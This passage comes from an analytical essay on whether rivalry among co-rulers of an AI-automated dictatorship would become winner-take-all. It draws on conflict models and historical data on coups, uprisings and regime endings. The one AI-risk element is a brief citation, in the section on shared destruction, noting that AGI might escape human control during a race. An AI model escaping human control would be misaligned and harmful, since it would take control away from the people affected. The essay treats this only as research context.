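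Binding promises can cause conflict as well as prevent it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, warns in its *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. The warning is about bargaining between AI systems, but rulers could make the same mistake. Suppose two co-rulers each instruct their AI systems never to accept less than 60 percent of the state's revenue, hoping the other will give way. No division can satisfy both instructions, and if neither can be reversed, a fight goes ahead even though either ruler would have called it off.

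The timing of a deal matters for a similar reason. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that agreements tend to reflect mutual benefit if they are made before anyone knows who will be strong, and bargaining power if they are made later. The members of a ruling group might therefore find it easiest to bind themselves before they can tell whom automation will favour. But they may not yet have a system they can trust to enforce the deal. By the time they do, one of them may already control the most capable AI and would give up a likely victory by signing.

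## The view that rivalry would become winner-take-all

The winner-take-all view holds that AI would make even a small advantage between rulers decisive. A ruler who expected to win everything would then have little reason to sign a deal, while any co-ruler expecting to lose everything would have reason to attack first. How plausible this is depends on how reliably an advantage in AI would win a fight, whether those falling behind would fight early, and whether the winners would then turn on one another. Economists and political scientists have modeled each of these questions, though mostly to explain wars, lobbying and juntas.

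### How far an advantage decides a fight

A contest success function is a formula that turns the resources each side commits to a fight into its chance of winning. In the economist Gordon Tullock's version, a ruler with resources *r* who faces a rival with resources *s* wins with probability *r*ᵐ/(*r*ᵐ + *s*ᵐ). With more rivals, the denominator includes each one's resources, raised to the same power. The exponent *m* measures how decisive an advantage is. If one ruler has 60 drones and the other has 40, the stronger wins 60 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 69 percent of the time, or 3,600/(3,600 + 1,600), when *m* is 2.

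| *m* | Stronger side's chance with a 60–40 split | Stronger side's chance with a 51–49 split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 2 | 69% | 52% |
| 5 | 88% | 55% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 98% |

A moderate advantage becomes nearly decisive at fairly low values of *m*, but a tiny one does so only when *m* is enormous. In the extreme case, the larger force always wins. Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that this assumption underlies the standard Lanchester equations of military combat.

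Small advantages could still matter if rulers fought repeatedly and used what they won in the next round. The formula can also give each side's share of the prize instead of its chance of winning all of it. Suppose two rulers start at 60–40 and put everything they have into each round. If *m* is 2, the split becomes 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4. If *m* is 1, it stays at 60–40, and if *m* is 0.5, the gap closes. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer 2000) reaches a similar conclusion. Winning makes later wins more likely, so one side will probably dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

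There are reasons to expect AI to raise *m*. A good regiment cannot transfer its skill to the rest of the army, but a ruler can copy better software to every drone at once. A successful cyber-attack may also add the loser's weapons to the winner's. But the weaker ruler might happen to find a flaw in the stronger one's systems and win with a single attack. If such luck often decided fights, *m* would be low even though the winner took everything, because being stronger beforehand would help little. No ruling group has yet fought over AI systems of this kind, so there are no data to estimate *m* from.

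Tullock's formula also favours the winner-take-all view because it assumes that a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. Hirshleifer's alternative makes success depend on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. In one of his examples, one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The less eager player does best by not fighting, and still gets 6.7 percent. Two equally eager players may both stay unarmed. Under Tullock's formula this could never last, because the smallest force would capture the whole prize.

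Hirshleifer expects the ratio version to fit uniform battlefields, full information and weapons that keep working. He expects the difference version to fit places with refuges, poor information, and victors who get tired or distracted. Automation would probably move fights among rulers towards the ratio version, since drones do not tire and constant surveillance would leave few places to hide. Its effect on information is harder to predict, because a co-ruler's ability to hack the others' systems might stay hidden until he used it. Better weapons may make peace less likely even under the difference version. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that advances in weaponry are an important driver of conflict and less often help to resolve it.

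### Fighting early to avoid a worse peace

Fighting is destructive, so rulers who agree on each side's chance of winning should be able to divide the prize accordingly and avoid the damage. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem that arises when power is shifting. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell shows that the same reasoning applies to several kinds of conflict, including coups.

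Suppose a co-ruler and his rival would each have an even chance of winning a fight today, but the rival's chance will rise to 90 percent once new AI systems enter service. Control of the state is worth 1 per period, and a fight permanently destroys a fifth of that. If the co-ruler fights now, he can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per period. If he waits, he can get at most 1 in the present period. After that, the rival could expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 per period from fighting and will not settle for less, which leaves the co-ruler at most 0.28.

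With one later period, the co-ruler gets up to 1.28 from peace and only 0.8 from fighting now, so he should wait. With five later periods, the two are equal. With ten, he gets at most 3.8 from peace and 4.4 from fighting, so he should fight now. A long future makes an early fight rational because, if he kept the peace, he would have to live with the worse terms for longer. This assumes that he cares about later periods as much as the present and that he can bargain the rival down to 0.72. An impatient ruler would be readier to take the 1 today. If the rival could dictate terms, he would leave the co-ruler only 0.08 per later period, and fighting now would be better with just two later periods.

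Another deal would suit both of them better. If the rival gave the co-ruler slightly more than 0.4 in each of the eleven periods, the co-ruler would get more than by fighting, and the rival would keep almost 6.6 instead of the 4.4 he expects from a fight now. But after the new systems arrive, the rival would get less than 0.6 per period from this deal when he could get 0.72 by fighting, so he would break it, and the co-ruler knows this.

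Neither man has misjudged the odds or the other's motives. Fearon stresses that a declining state in this position attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it fears being attacked later. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising side in these models wants to avoid a fight while its power grows. In a ruling group, the likely attacker would therefore be someone like a defence minister whose soldiers are about to be replaced by drones under the leader's command, while the leader would urge patience.

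When rulers care enough about a long future, a declining one prefers to fight if the shift in the odds, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a fight, exceeds the fraction that the fight destroys. In the example, the odds shift by 0.4 and a fight destroys 0.2 of the prize, so the comparison is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 against 0.2. If a fight destroyed more than about 29 percent of the prize, peace could hold despite the same shift. If it destroyed a fifth, a shift of less than 25 percentage points would not cause a fight.

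A ruler who moves slowly may therefore win everything without a fight. Powell explains a model of Fearon's in which each concession makes the rival only slightly stronger. The rival keeps demanding exactly as much as the other side will give up without fighting, and the other side loses its position bit by bit. These small grabs succeed even when everyone can see them, whereas in Svolik's theory they succeed partly because the allies cannot see clearly what the leader is doing. In Fearon's model, a fight breaks out only if one concession sharply shifts the odds of winning, as handing over a strategic mountain pass might. Co-rulers might let the leader award dozens of AI contracts to his friends but fight over a decision to put all the armed drones under one command.

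A large advantage from striking first can also make bargains collapse. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that whichever co-ruler strikes first wins 65 percent of the time, and that a fight again destroys a fifth of the prize. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize to each. To hold back, they would together need 1.04, which is more than the whole prize. Repeated dealings cannot build trust either, because the victim will not be around to retaliate. With AI, a co-ruler might strike first by cancelling everyone else's access to the systems.

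Fearon doubts that the advantage of attacking first often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders put great weight on striking first, they did not reason that one side would attack no matter what the diplomats agreed. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage leaves fewer bargains both sides would accept, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

Some people might argue that rulers would have to fight for supreme control over AI because it cannot be shared. Powell replies that two sides could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds as in a fight, and avoid the damage. They don't do this because the loser could refuse to accept the result. An AI system able to enforce the result would remove that obstacle if both sides trusted the system.

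### What writers on AI have argued

Most writing that applies these ideas to AI is about countries and companies. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's argument to conclude that pre-emptive war is a significant risk before one state develops superintelligence. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a race between the United States and China.

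In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) argues that the fight for control of AGI may matter more than who ends up controlling it. He compares the states and private laboratories developing AGI to passengers who crash a car by fighting over the steering wheel. A state might even launch a pre-emptive strike merely because it believed a rival was making progress. As a remedy, Young proposes a consortium whose members share their trained models and lose access within 72 hours of a verified breach. The shared pool becomes more valuable as more developers join, so members lose more by leaving.

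Young's proof sketch that cooperation can last under certain conditions relies on a result about games that repeat forever, in which players can punish a cheat later. Fearon's gunslingers are in danger because the victim cannot retaliate. In Young's equations, a developer who cheats gains capability but never eliminates anyone, so they leave out the outcome that the winner-take-all view is about. Losing access to a shared pool would deter a co-ruler who still needed it, but not one who was about to take it over.

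Applying these arguments about states to a ruling group is an inference, and co-rulers differ from states in ways that could make a winner-take-all fight more or less likely. States have borders, separate economies and sometimes nuclear weapons, which limit how much a state can lose overnight. Co-rulers may all depend on the same computer systems, so the balance of power between them could shift enough in a day to meet Powell's condition. But they can watch each other more closely than states can, and they have more to trade, including posts, money and marriages between their families.

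Even for states, the case for racing is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate what they would gain by winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. The same could happen inside a ruling group. A co-ruler who secretly built a private drone force for protection would give the others a reason to build their own once they found out.

### Which groups of winners would hold together

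A ruler who needs partners to win still has to deal with them afterwards. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, a coalition of partners with power 3, 4 and 5 is stable because any two who expelled the third would then turn on each other.

If the strongest partner's power grows to 6 or 7, nothing changes, because he still does not outweigh the other two combined. At 8 he does, and he rules alone. Of these models, this one comes closest to the claim that a small advantage brings total control, but the advantage matters only when it takes one member past half of the total power.

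The partners with 3 and 4 might see this coming. While the strongest still has 5, they outweigh him by 7 to 5 and could remove him. On Powell's reasoning, they should do so early. But the partner with 4 would then eliminate the partner with 3. The partner with 3 therefore gains nothing by helping and may prefer to be eliminated later. The strongest partner could win without a fight because the other two cannot trust each other. This argument goes beyond the original model, in which each member's power stays fixed.

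When members are nearly equal and a bare majority of power is enough, the size of the group decides whether it holds:

- **Two members** do not hold but **three** do, just as with powers of 3, 4 and 5.
- **Four or five** do not, because three of them have a majority and can expel the rest, knowing that a group of three will last.
- **Six** do not either. Three members are only half the group, but unless the two halves are exactly equal, some three slightly outweigh the other three.
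- **Seven** hold. Three members are now too few to expel the others, and any four, five or six who did so would form a group that breaks up in turn.

By the same reasoning, the next stable size is fifteen. One death in a group of seven could therefore lead to three more members losing their places. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, draw the milder conclusion that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. The exact sizes depend on members having nearly equal power and on a bare majority of power being enough to expel someone. In the earlier example with Stalin, five members of very unequal power held together. If expulsion took more than two-thirds of the power, even two near-equals would be safe from each other.

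The model also assumes that the more powerful side always wins, which amounts to setting *m* at infinity in Tullock's formula. If *m* were 2, a ruler with power 8 who attacked partners with a combined 7 would win only 57 percent of the time. Many rulers would rather keep their partners than take that risk. The model therefore fits AI best if AI makes fights very predictable, and less well if hacking makes their results depend on luck.

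### Whether abundance would make sharing cheap

The main reason to think that rulers would not fight to the end, even if they could, is that an automated economy might be so productive that a small share would satisfy anyone. But abundance reduces conflict only if extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer. Otherwise, a larger prize does not make peace more attractive. If control in the earlier example were worth a million per period instead of 1, the co-ruler with ten later periods would still prefer 4.4 million from fighting to 3.8 million from peace.

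Suppose that each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction, and that a defeated ruler is left with 1 unit. A fight has even odds and destroys a fifth of the total wealth. If the total is 10 units, a ruler would accept as little as 28 percent of it rather than fight. If it is 1,000, he would accept less than 3 percent, and if it is a million, less than a tenth of 1 percent. At that point almost any division is better for both sides than a fight.

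The calculation is about rulers who want what wealth can buy. Some want to be in charge, or want nobody else to be, and a rich country has no more power to share than a poor one. Wealth also would not remove the fear of living on payments that a sole ruler could stop, which follows from McGovern's argument about lost power.

A larger prize may also attract more competition. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies and finds that firms above a critical market size race for AGI even though reaching it has negative expected value for them. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) finds that rivalry without a ruler can last only if everyone has enough income to survive and fighting is not too decisive. Abundance could provide the income, but one side might still dominate if a modest advantage were enough to win most fights.

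The losing side's share may matter more than total wealth. Powell describes a faction that takes its country into a foreign war because victory would help it stay in power. The less a faction would receive out of power, the more it is tempted to do this. If each faction would get half of the country's resources whoever ruled, the temptation would disappear. Abundance would therefore calm rivalry most if the winners had to share it, but the winner-take-all view assumes that nobody could force them to.

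### What a fight would destroy and what losers could keep

A co-ruler would be safer if he could wreck the AI systems as he lost. Under Powell's condition, a fight that destroyed more than a third of the prize would remove the motive for an early attack, even if the rival's odds of winning were going to rise from 50 to 100 percent. A battle over data centres might do that much damage, but a takeover using stolen passwords would do very little. The danger is therefore greatest where someone can capture the systems intact.

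Shared destruction may deter people less than one would expect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that developers may race as if there were no risk, however large the possible catastrophe. If AGI escapes human control, the winner and the loser of the race suffer alike. A developer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway faces that danger whether or not he races, so only the advantage of being first affects his choice. A co-ruler tempted to deploy an unreliable AI system before his rivals might reason the same way. He would have more reason to avoid an open battle, because he could prevent it by not starting it.

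Losers may also keep enough power to bargain. Newson and Trebbi argue that the balance among factions in many existing dictatorships makes the winner-take-all metaphor misleading. Egorov and Sonin add that members of a wider oligarchy may prefer to protect their existing income rather than challenge the system. These findings concern groups whose members have human followers. With full automation, a co-ruler would need another source of power that the winner could not take over, such as his own AI hardware or a veto that nobody could bypass.

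A rising ruler might want his rivals to have such protection. Fearon points out that a state whose power is growing can avoid attack by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. A leader about to take command of an automated army could likewise hand part of it to the co-rulers who would otherwise attack him first. This would work only if he could not take it back once the danger had passed.

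## How often insiders remove leaders, and how often they end regimes

All three views assume that a dictator has most to fear from the people around him. The evidence for this is good, at least for the second half of the twentieth century. There is much weaker evidence for the larger claim that most authoritarian regimes end through elite splits, and since about 2000 the evidence has mostly been against it.

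### How dictators have left office

Svolik studied 316 dictators who held office for at least a day and lost it unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205 (68 percent) and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Removal by insiders is still by far the most common outcome after excluding leaders who lasted less than a year, who may have fallen because they were inexperienced or never had a firm hold on power.

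The 13 unclear cases could move the insiders' share only within a range of 65 to 69 percent. The exits that Svolik leaves out matter more. He excludes leaders who died naturally and those who left by constitutional means, such as losing an election, being voted out by a ruling body or being succeeded by an heir. He wants cases in which the leader most plausibly left against his will, since it is unsurprising for an insider to replace a leader who agreed to go. The 68 percent is therefore the insiders' share of forced removals, and it doesn't measure how many dictators are forced out.

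According to McGovern, roughly two-thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data lost power unconstitutionally. Insiders removed 68 percent of those, or about 45 percent of all dictators. If McGovern's total includes leaders who were still in office in 2008, the insiders' share of all exits would be somewhat higher.

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, give a lower figure from another dataset. Of all the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, a third fell to coups by the military or other insiders and only 7 percent to nonviolent mass protests. Part of the gap may arise because this dataset runs later, into years when coups were rare. They also warn that an exit that looks regular can hide a soft palace coup. Erich Honecker cited poor health when he stepped down as East Germany's party leader in October 1989, but his colleagues had pressed him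 to quit. They feared that his hard line against the growing protests would bring them all down, and they soon fell even without him. Cases like this suggest that insiders removed more than a third of the leaders who fell.

Other borderline cases could lower Svolik's number. He counts Khrushchev's fall as a coup, although two party committees voted to remove him. Svolik's own examples of constitutional exits include a vote by a ruling body, so a researcher who took the committees' votes at face value would not count Khrushchev.

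The bigger difficulty for a question about automation is that Svolik's category of insiders combines co-rulers with agents who are supposed to carry out orders. It covers the leader's inner circle, the government and the repressive apparatus, so it includes both the Soviet politicians who removed Khrushchev and the military officers who ousted Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966. A colonel who seizes the palace with a tank battalion may never have had any say in how the country was run. His coup is a mutiny by an agent, and obedient machines would prevent it. Svolik's totals do not separate such mutinies from splits among co-rulers, so we cannot tell how many of the 205 removals would have been possible without disloyal soldiers.

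Insiders' share of exits is also a poor measure of how much danger they pose. If automation had prevented every uprising and every resignation under public pressure in Svolik's data, and changed nothing else, insiders would account for 205 of the remaining 241 exits, or 85 percent. Their share would be 17 percentage points higher with the same number of coups.

### How often the regime falls with the leader

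Geddes and colleagues built their dataset because regimes often survive the fall of a leader. It covers 280 regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime as the rules about who can rule and who has a say. A regime ends if an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, if a group with different rules replaces it by force, or if the rulers themselves change the rules so much that power passes to a different group.

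By this definition, a coup may or may not end a regime. Coups removed two of the three leaders of Argentina's 1966 to 1973 military dictatorship, but officers governed throughout. In Bolivia, two coups each ended a regime. President René Barrientos had governed through an alliance of one army faction with civilian groups. After he died in 1969, General Alfredo Ovando took power from Barrientos's constitutional successor and installed a junta of top officers. Two years later Colonel Hugo Banzer, an exiled former officer, replaced the junta with his own personal rule. Barrientos, Ovando and Banzer had all been military officers, and some other datasets would record their rule as one long military regime.

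Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in the data ended the regime. Insiders also removed about 45 percent of dictators, but the match is a coincidence. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of dictatorship. Geddes and colleagues calculated how likely a leader was to lose power in a given year, and how likely the regime was to fall, leaving out leaders who died naturally or lost power to a foreign invasion:

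| Who controls policy, appointments and the security forces | Leaders ousted per year | Regimes ended per year |
|---|---|---|
| A royal family (monarchy) | About 5% | About 2% |
| A ruling party | A bit higher than in monarchies | Much lower than the leaders' rate |
| The officer corps (military regime) | 16–20% | About 13% |
| One dominant person (personalist regime) | Similar to the regimes' rate | Similar to the leaders' rate |

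A monarchy therefore loses two or three rulers for each time the monarchy itself falls, partly because a royal family can replace a king without giving up the throne. A military regime loses only one or two. Personalist regimes rarely outlive the person who dominates them, although the Duvalier family in Haiti passed power from father to son. Geddes and colleagues do not class every regime led by an officer as military. Idi Amin was a general, but they class his regime as personalist because he shut most of the army out of his decisions.

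The type of regime matters for the three views because automation could produce either kind. If the machines obeyed one man, the regime would resemble a personalist one, and whoever removed him would probably be founding a new regime. If they obeyed a party committee or a family council, its members might replace their leader many times and go on ruling. We cannot use the historical rates to predict how long either regime would last, because they reflect armies, crowds and foreign enemies as well as rivalry at the top. The rates do suggest that a regime can last a very long time even if its leaders split often.

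Personal rule also complicates the earlier finding that 87 percent of regimes survived through the year after a dictator died in office. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018) reports that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis when he had concentrated great power in his own hands. A ruler with an obedient AI workforce would fit that description unusually well, so his death might cause a crisis unless he had arranged for the machines to obey an heir.

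### What brought regimes down

Coups were the most common way for regimes to fall between 1946 and 2000, but they ended only about a third of the 198 that fell, fewer than one would expect if elite splits ended most regimes. Protests ended 16 percent, and the other half ended through elections, insurgencies, foreign invasions or changes of the rules by insiders. These figures come from *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020), which extended the same dataset to 2017.

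Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only about 9 percent of the regimes that fell, and protests ended 23 percent. Frantz and colleagues describe protests as tied with elections as the most common way regimes fell. But Diendan's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, an essay that appears to use the same data, reports that of 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, 19 lost power through elections and ten fell to protests. The tie may involve only one kind of election, because the dataset separates elections that the incumbent loses from elections in which no incumbent runs. Both sources add that many of the elections followed mass protests.

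Nine percent of about 44 regimes is only four, so two or three more coups would have changed the percentage a lot. Over the whole period from 1946 to 2017, coups ended roughly 70 of about 240 regimes, or less than 30 percent.

Comparing those 70 with Svolik's 205 removals by insiders suggests that roughly a third of the removals also ended the regime. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover somewhat different countries and years, and Svolik's insiders need not be soldiers. But the result is what we would expect if most people who overthrow a leader want his job more than they want a different system.

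These figures cannot rule out a looser version of the claim about regimes, that elite splits contributed to most breakdowns even though coups caused few of them. A ruling group may split before the crowd wins or the election takes place. Some members want to shoot and others want to negotiate, and the regime gives way because the second group prevails. Svolik notes that classic studies of democratization gave this role to "soft-liners" within the regime, but that the first push often came from mass pressure. Datasets that give each ending a single label cannot be used to check the looser claim.

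The looser version is less useful for the automation question than it seems. When a ruling group splits over whether to shoot at protesters, it is splitting over a problem that full automation is supposed to remove. These splits are evidence that rulers can fall out, but not that they would do so without protests.

Insurgency has been a less visible way for regimes to end than coups or protests, but it can still destroy a regime that has survived both. Bashar al-Asad, who took power in Syria in 2000, outlasted the protests of 2011 and more than a decade of civil war. Neither his inner circle nor unarmed protesters had removed him by December 2024, when rebels took Damascus and he fled to Russia.

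### Fewer coups, more revolts

The ways leaders lost office changed over the same period. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, used Svolik's records up to 2008 and added their own up to 2012. In the 1960s and 1970s, coups removed about half of all autocrats who lost office. In the last decade of the data, they removed fewer than 10 percent. After the Cold War, the share removed by revolts, which include strikes, riots and mass protests, rose from 4 to 12 percent. From 2010 to 2012, the years of the Arab uprisings, that share was one in four.

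Kendall-Taylor and Frantz define a coup as an illegal seizure of power by the military, so their figures would miss a leader removed by party colleagues, as Khrushchev was. But they use the same definition throughout, so it can't explain such a large decline in coups. Even 12 percent is still a small share. Most of the leaders who no longer fell to coups left through civil wars, elections or term limits, or died in office.

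*The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, gives two main explanations for the decline of coups. The first is that there were fewer military regimes, in which officers used coups to change leaders much as a parliament uses a vote of no confidence. These regimes made up 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and under 10 percent by the time of the essay. The second is that Western governments began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments. The United States did this after the Egyptian army overthrew President Mohamed Morsi in 2013, though it partly resumed military aid the following year.

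Neither explanation implies that rulers had learned to get along. Geddes and colleagues found that the proportion of personalist regimes grew steadily after 1946, until they rivalled party regimes as the most common kind. On Svolik's theory, coups should become rare once a leader has beaten his allies, so some of the decline may reflect dictators who had already won. A low coup rate could therefore mean either that members of the ruling group trusted each other or that one of them had defeated the rest.

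Coups then returned in Africa, so the decline in the figures up to 2012 did not mean that coups were dying out. Between August 2020 and August 2023, soldiers seized power twice in Mali, twice in Burkina Faso, and once each in Guinea, Sudan, Niger and Gabon. In October 2025 an army unit took over in Madagascar after weeks of youth protests, and in November officers seized power in Guinea-Bissau.

This wave is weaker evidence about how dictatorships end than the number of coups might suggest. The presidents overthrown in Mali in 2020, Burkina Faso in January 2022 and Niger in 2023 had all won elections, so these coups began military rule rather than ending a dictatorship. Three other coups are more relevant. The second coups in Mali and Burkina Faso came from inside the new military governments. Colonel Assimi Goïta removed the interim president whose vice-president he was, and Captain Ibrahim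 Traoré removed the officer who had taken power eight months earlier. The army stayed in charge both times. In Gabon, General Brice Oligui Nguema, who commanded President Ali Bongo's guard, ended more than half a century of rule by the Bongo family.

The men in charge of protecting the president led both the Gabonese and Nigerien coups. An automated guard could have prevented these coups only if it took its orders from the president rather than its commander. Whether such a guard could have kept Khrushchev in power would have depended on the same condition.

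Coup attempts are unusual in any one year. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts worldwide since 1950, about half of them successful. They occurred over more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024. These totals come from a dataset that includes coups against elected governments, so they cannot be used simply to extend Svolik's count of 205.

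### Which claim holds up

How strong the insiders look depends on what one counts and when:

| What fell | Period | Insiders or coups | Uprisings or protests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders forced out unconstitutionally | 1946–2008 | 68% | 11% | Svolik |
| All autocratic leaders who fell | 1950–2012 | A third | 7% (nonviolent only) | Croissant and colleagues |
| Regimes | 1946–2000 | About a third | 16% | Frantz and colleagues |
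| Regimes | 2001–2017 | 9% | 23% | Frantz and colleagues |

When someone forced a dictator out between 1946 and 2008, it was usually an insider, and insiders removed more than six times as many leaders as uprisings did. By 2012, however, revolts were unseating a larger share of autocrats than coups were, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. The evidence does not support the broader claim that most authoritarian regimes end through elite splits, at least if only coups count as splits.

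The view that rivalry survives automation requires only that members of ruling groups often turn on their leader, so the narrower claim is enough to support it. That claim does not support the hope that their quarrels would bring down the whole system. Outsiders played a large part in ending the regimes that fell, by voting, protesting or fighting, and full automation would make most of these outsiders much easier to resist.

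### What happens to the loser, and to everyone else

What happened to leaders after they fell partly tests the winner-take-all view. Using another dataset on political leaders, Geddes and colleagues found that 69 percent of ousted personalist dictators went into exile or to prison or were killed, compared with 37 percent of ousted leaders in party regimes. Outside military regimes, leaders fared worse when the regime fell with them, which left their fate to their enemies rather than their former allies.

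So losing everything was already the usual result in one kind of dictatorship but not in another, though their armies and weapons were broadly alike. The difference may depend partly on whether anyone can protect a fallen leader. A strong party or a professional army can outlast a change of regime and enforce a promise of immunity, but a personalist ruler leaves behind no institution that could do so. He therefore has good reason to refuse to negotiate, and Geddes and colleagues observe in *Why Dictatorships Fall* that such regimes often fight to the bitter end.

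AI could lead winners to treat deposed rivals more leniently or more harshly. Geddes and colleagues suggest that new dictatorships punish their predecessors because a living ex-dictator is a threat to them. A deposed co-ruler with no soldiers to call on would be less of a threat, so the winner could let him retire at little risk. But if he might have kept hidden access to the AI systems, the winner would have a strong reason to kill him.

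A change of ruler has rarely meant a change of system. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that only 20 percent of autocrats' exits led to democracy, compared with 10 percent after successful coups and 45 percent after revolts. Of the six coups that Croissant and colleagues identified during large nonviolent protests, four put another dictator in power. Democracy followed the coups in Pakistan in 1969 and Sudan in 1985, but the army later overthrew it in both countries.

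Egypt's army officers were willing to give up their leader but not their own position, even when millions of people wanted something else. In February 2011 the army forced out Hosni Mubarak during mass protests, and it then allowed elections. Two years later General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and in 2014 he became president himself.

These percentages do not prove that the method of removal decides what follows, because revolts may succeed more often in countries where democracy already had better prospects. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five regimes brought down by force gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or changes made by insiders. They express the same reservation about this finding, since the countries may have differed in ways that explain both the peaceful ending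 and the democracy.

A palace coup is also unlikely to change much because the plotters usually want to control the state, not weaken it, and they take over its police, prisons and files. In the past, they also took over the old ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, which gave the population some means of pressing for concessions. A co-ruler who captured a fully automated state would take over the machines without that dependence. Juntas have often negotiated a peaceful transfer to democracy, but only when their own survival in power seemed unlikely. If no one outside the ruling group could threaten it, a faction that won a split would not need to negotiate with anyone.

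## How datasets decide what ended a regime

The finding that coups ended only about a third of the authoritarian regimes that fell before 2000 depends on how researchers labelled each ending. Geddes and colleagues gave every regime a single label. QoG's *Regime Failure*, a codebook page for their data, lists "popular uprising" and "military coup" as separate choices, so a regime that fell to a crowd and a group of officers together has to be labelled as one or the other. Labelling it an uprising makes elite splits look rarer than labelling it a coup would.

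### One cause or several

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, introduced a dataset that allows for mixed endings. The published version of their Historical Regimes Data covers more than 2,000 regimes in 197 polities between 1789 and 2016. The polities include colonies and vanished states such as Bavaria. Coders chose among 14 categories, which fall roughly into these groups:

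| What drove the change | Categories |
|---|---|
| A seizure of power | Military coup; coup by another group |
| The sitting rulers | Self-coup, in which a leader takes much more power; guided liberalization; other guided change |
| The population | Popular uprising |
| War and foreign powers | Loss in a civil war; loss in a war between states; foreign intervention |
| Something else | Assassination; natural death of the leader; liberalization that the rulers did not guide; other process |
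| No change yet | Regime still exists |

The coders recorded the process they thought most important and, separately, every process that contributed. For China in 1949, they marked both civil war and popular uprising, and chose civil war as the main cause. For Russia in March 1917, they marked an uprising and an unguided liberalization, and chose the uprising.

Even when coders can record several causes, they may not record a split at the top. The Soviet Union's end in December 1991 has only one code, for unguided liberalization. Four months earlier, Mikhail Gorbachev's vice-president, defence minister and KGB chief had tried to seize power from him, and their failure helped Boris Yeltsin push him aside. A search of the data for regimes ended by coups would miss this split because the coup failed.

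Splits that the leader wins are also hard to find. In 1835 President Antonio López de Santa Anna of Mexico sided with the clergy, army officers and conservatives, and removed his reforming vice-president, Valentín Gómez Farías. The coders recorded this as both a coup and a self-coup, and listed the coup as the main cause even though Santa Anna remained president. Other self-coups, such as Alberto Fujimori's closure of Peru's Congress in 1992, targeted an elected legislature. A researcher would have to read the cases to know which self-coups were elite splits.

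Djuve and colleagues report that coups are the most common way for regimes to end, closely followed by changes guided by the rulers, but this order depends on how the categories are grouped. The most common single category is "other guided change", followed by military coups. Coups rank first when military coups are combined with coups by other groups, such as palace coups. But guided liberalization is more common than coups by other groups, so when it is also combined with "other guided change", the rulers' own changes rank first again. In *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes*, Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) estimate that incumbents, the people already in power, led about 35 percent of regime changes between 1789 and 2019. That figure is weak evidence about rivalry among dictators because it includes events such as colonies' transfers to self-rule and Britain's extension of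 the vote in 1832.

The long record also shows an earlier decline in regime-ending coups. They were fairly frequent in the 1840s and 1850s, rarer around 1900, and fairly frequent again in the 1930s, then peaked in the 1960s and 1970s before their recent decline. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and in the 1920s, and became almost as frequent again in the decade before 2016. A dataset that starts in 1946 covers only the last part of this pattern, so its trend may not continue.

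### How much has to change

A researcher has to decide that a regime has ended before labelling the ending. Djuve and colleagues use a less demanding standard for this than Geddes and colleagues. In the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues' Historical Regimes Data contain 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487 (280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy). Djuve and colleagues count short transitional governments separately, and they may record a new regime even when the same person stays in charge. For example, they date the end of one Russian regime to 4 March 2012, when Vladimir Putin won back the presidency in an election they consider widely fraudulent, and they label the change a self-coup.

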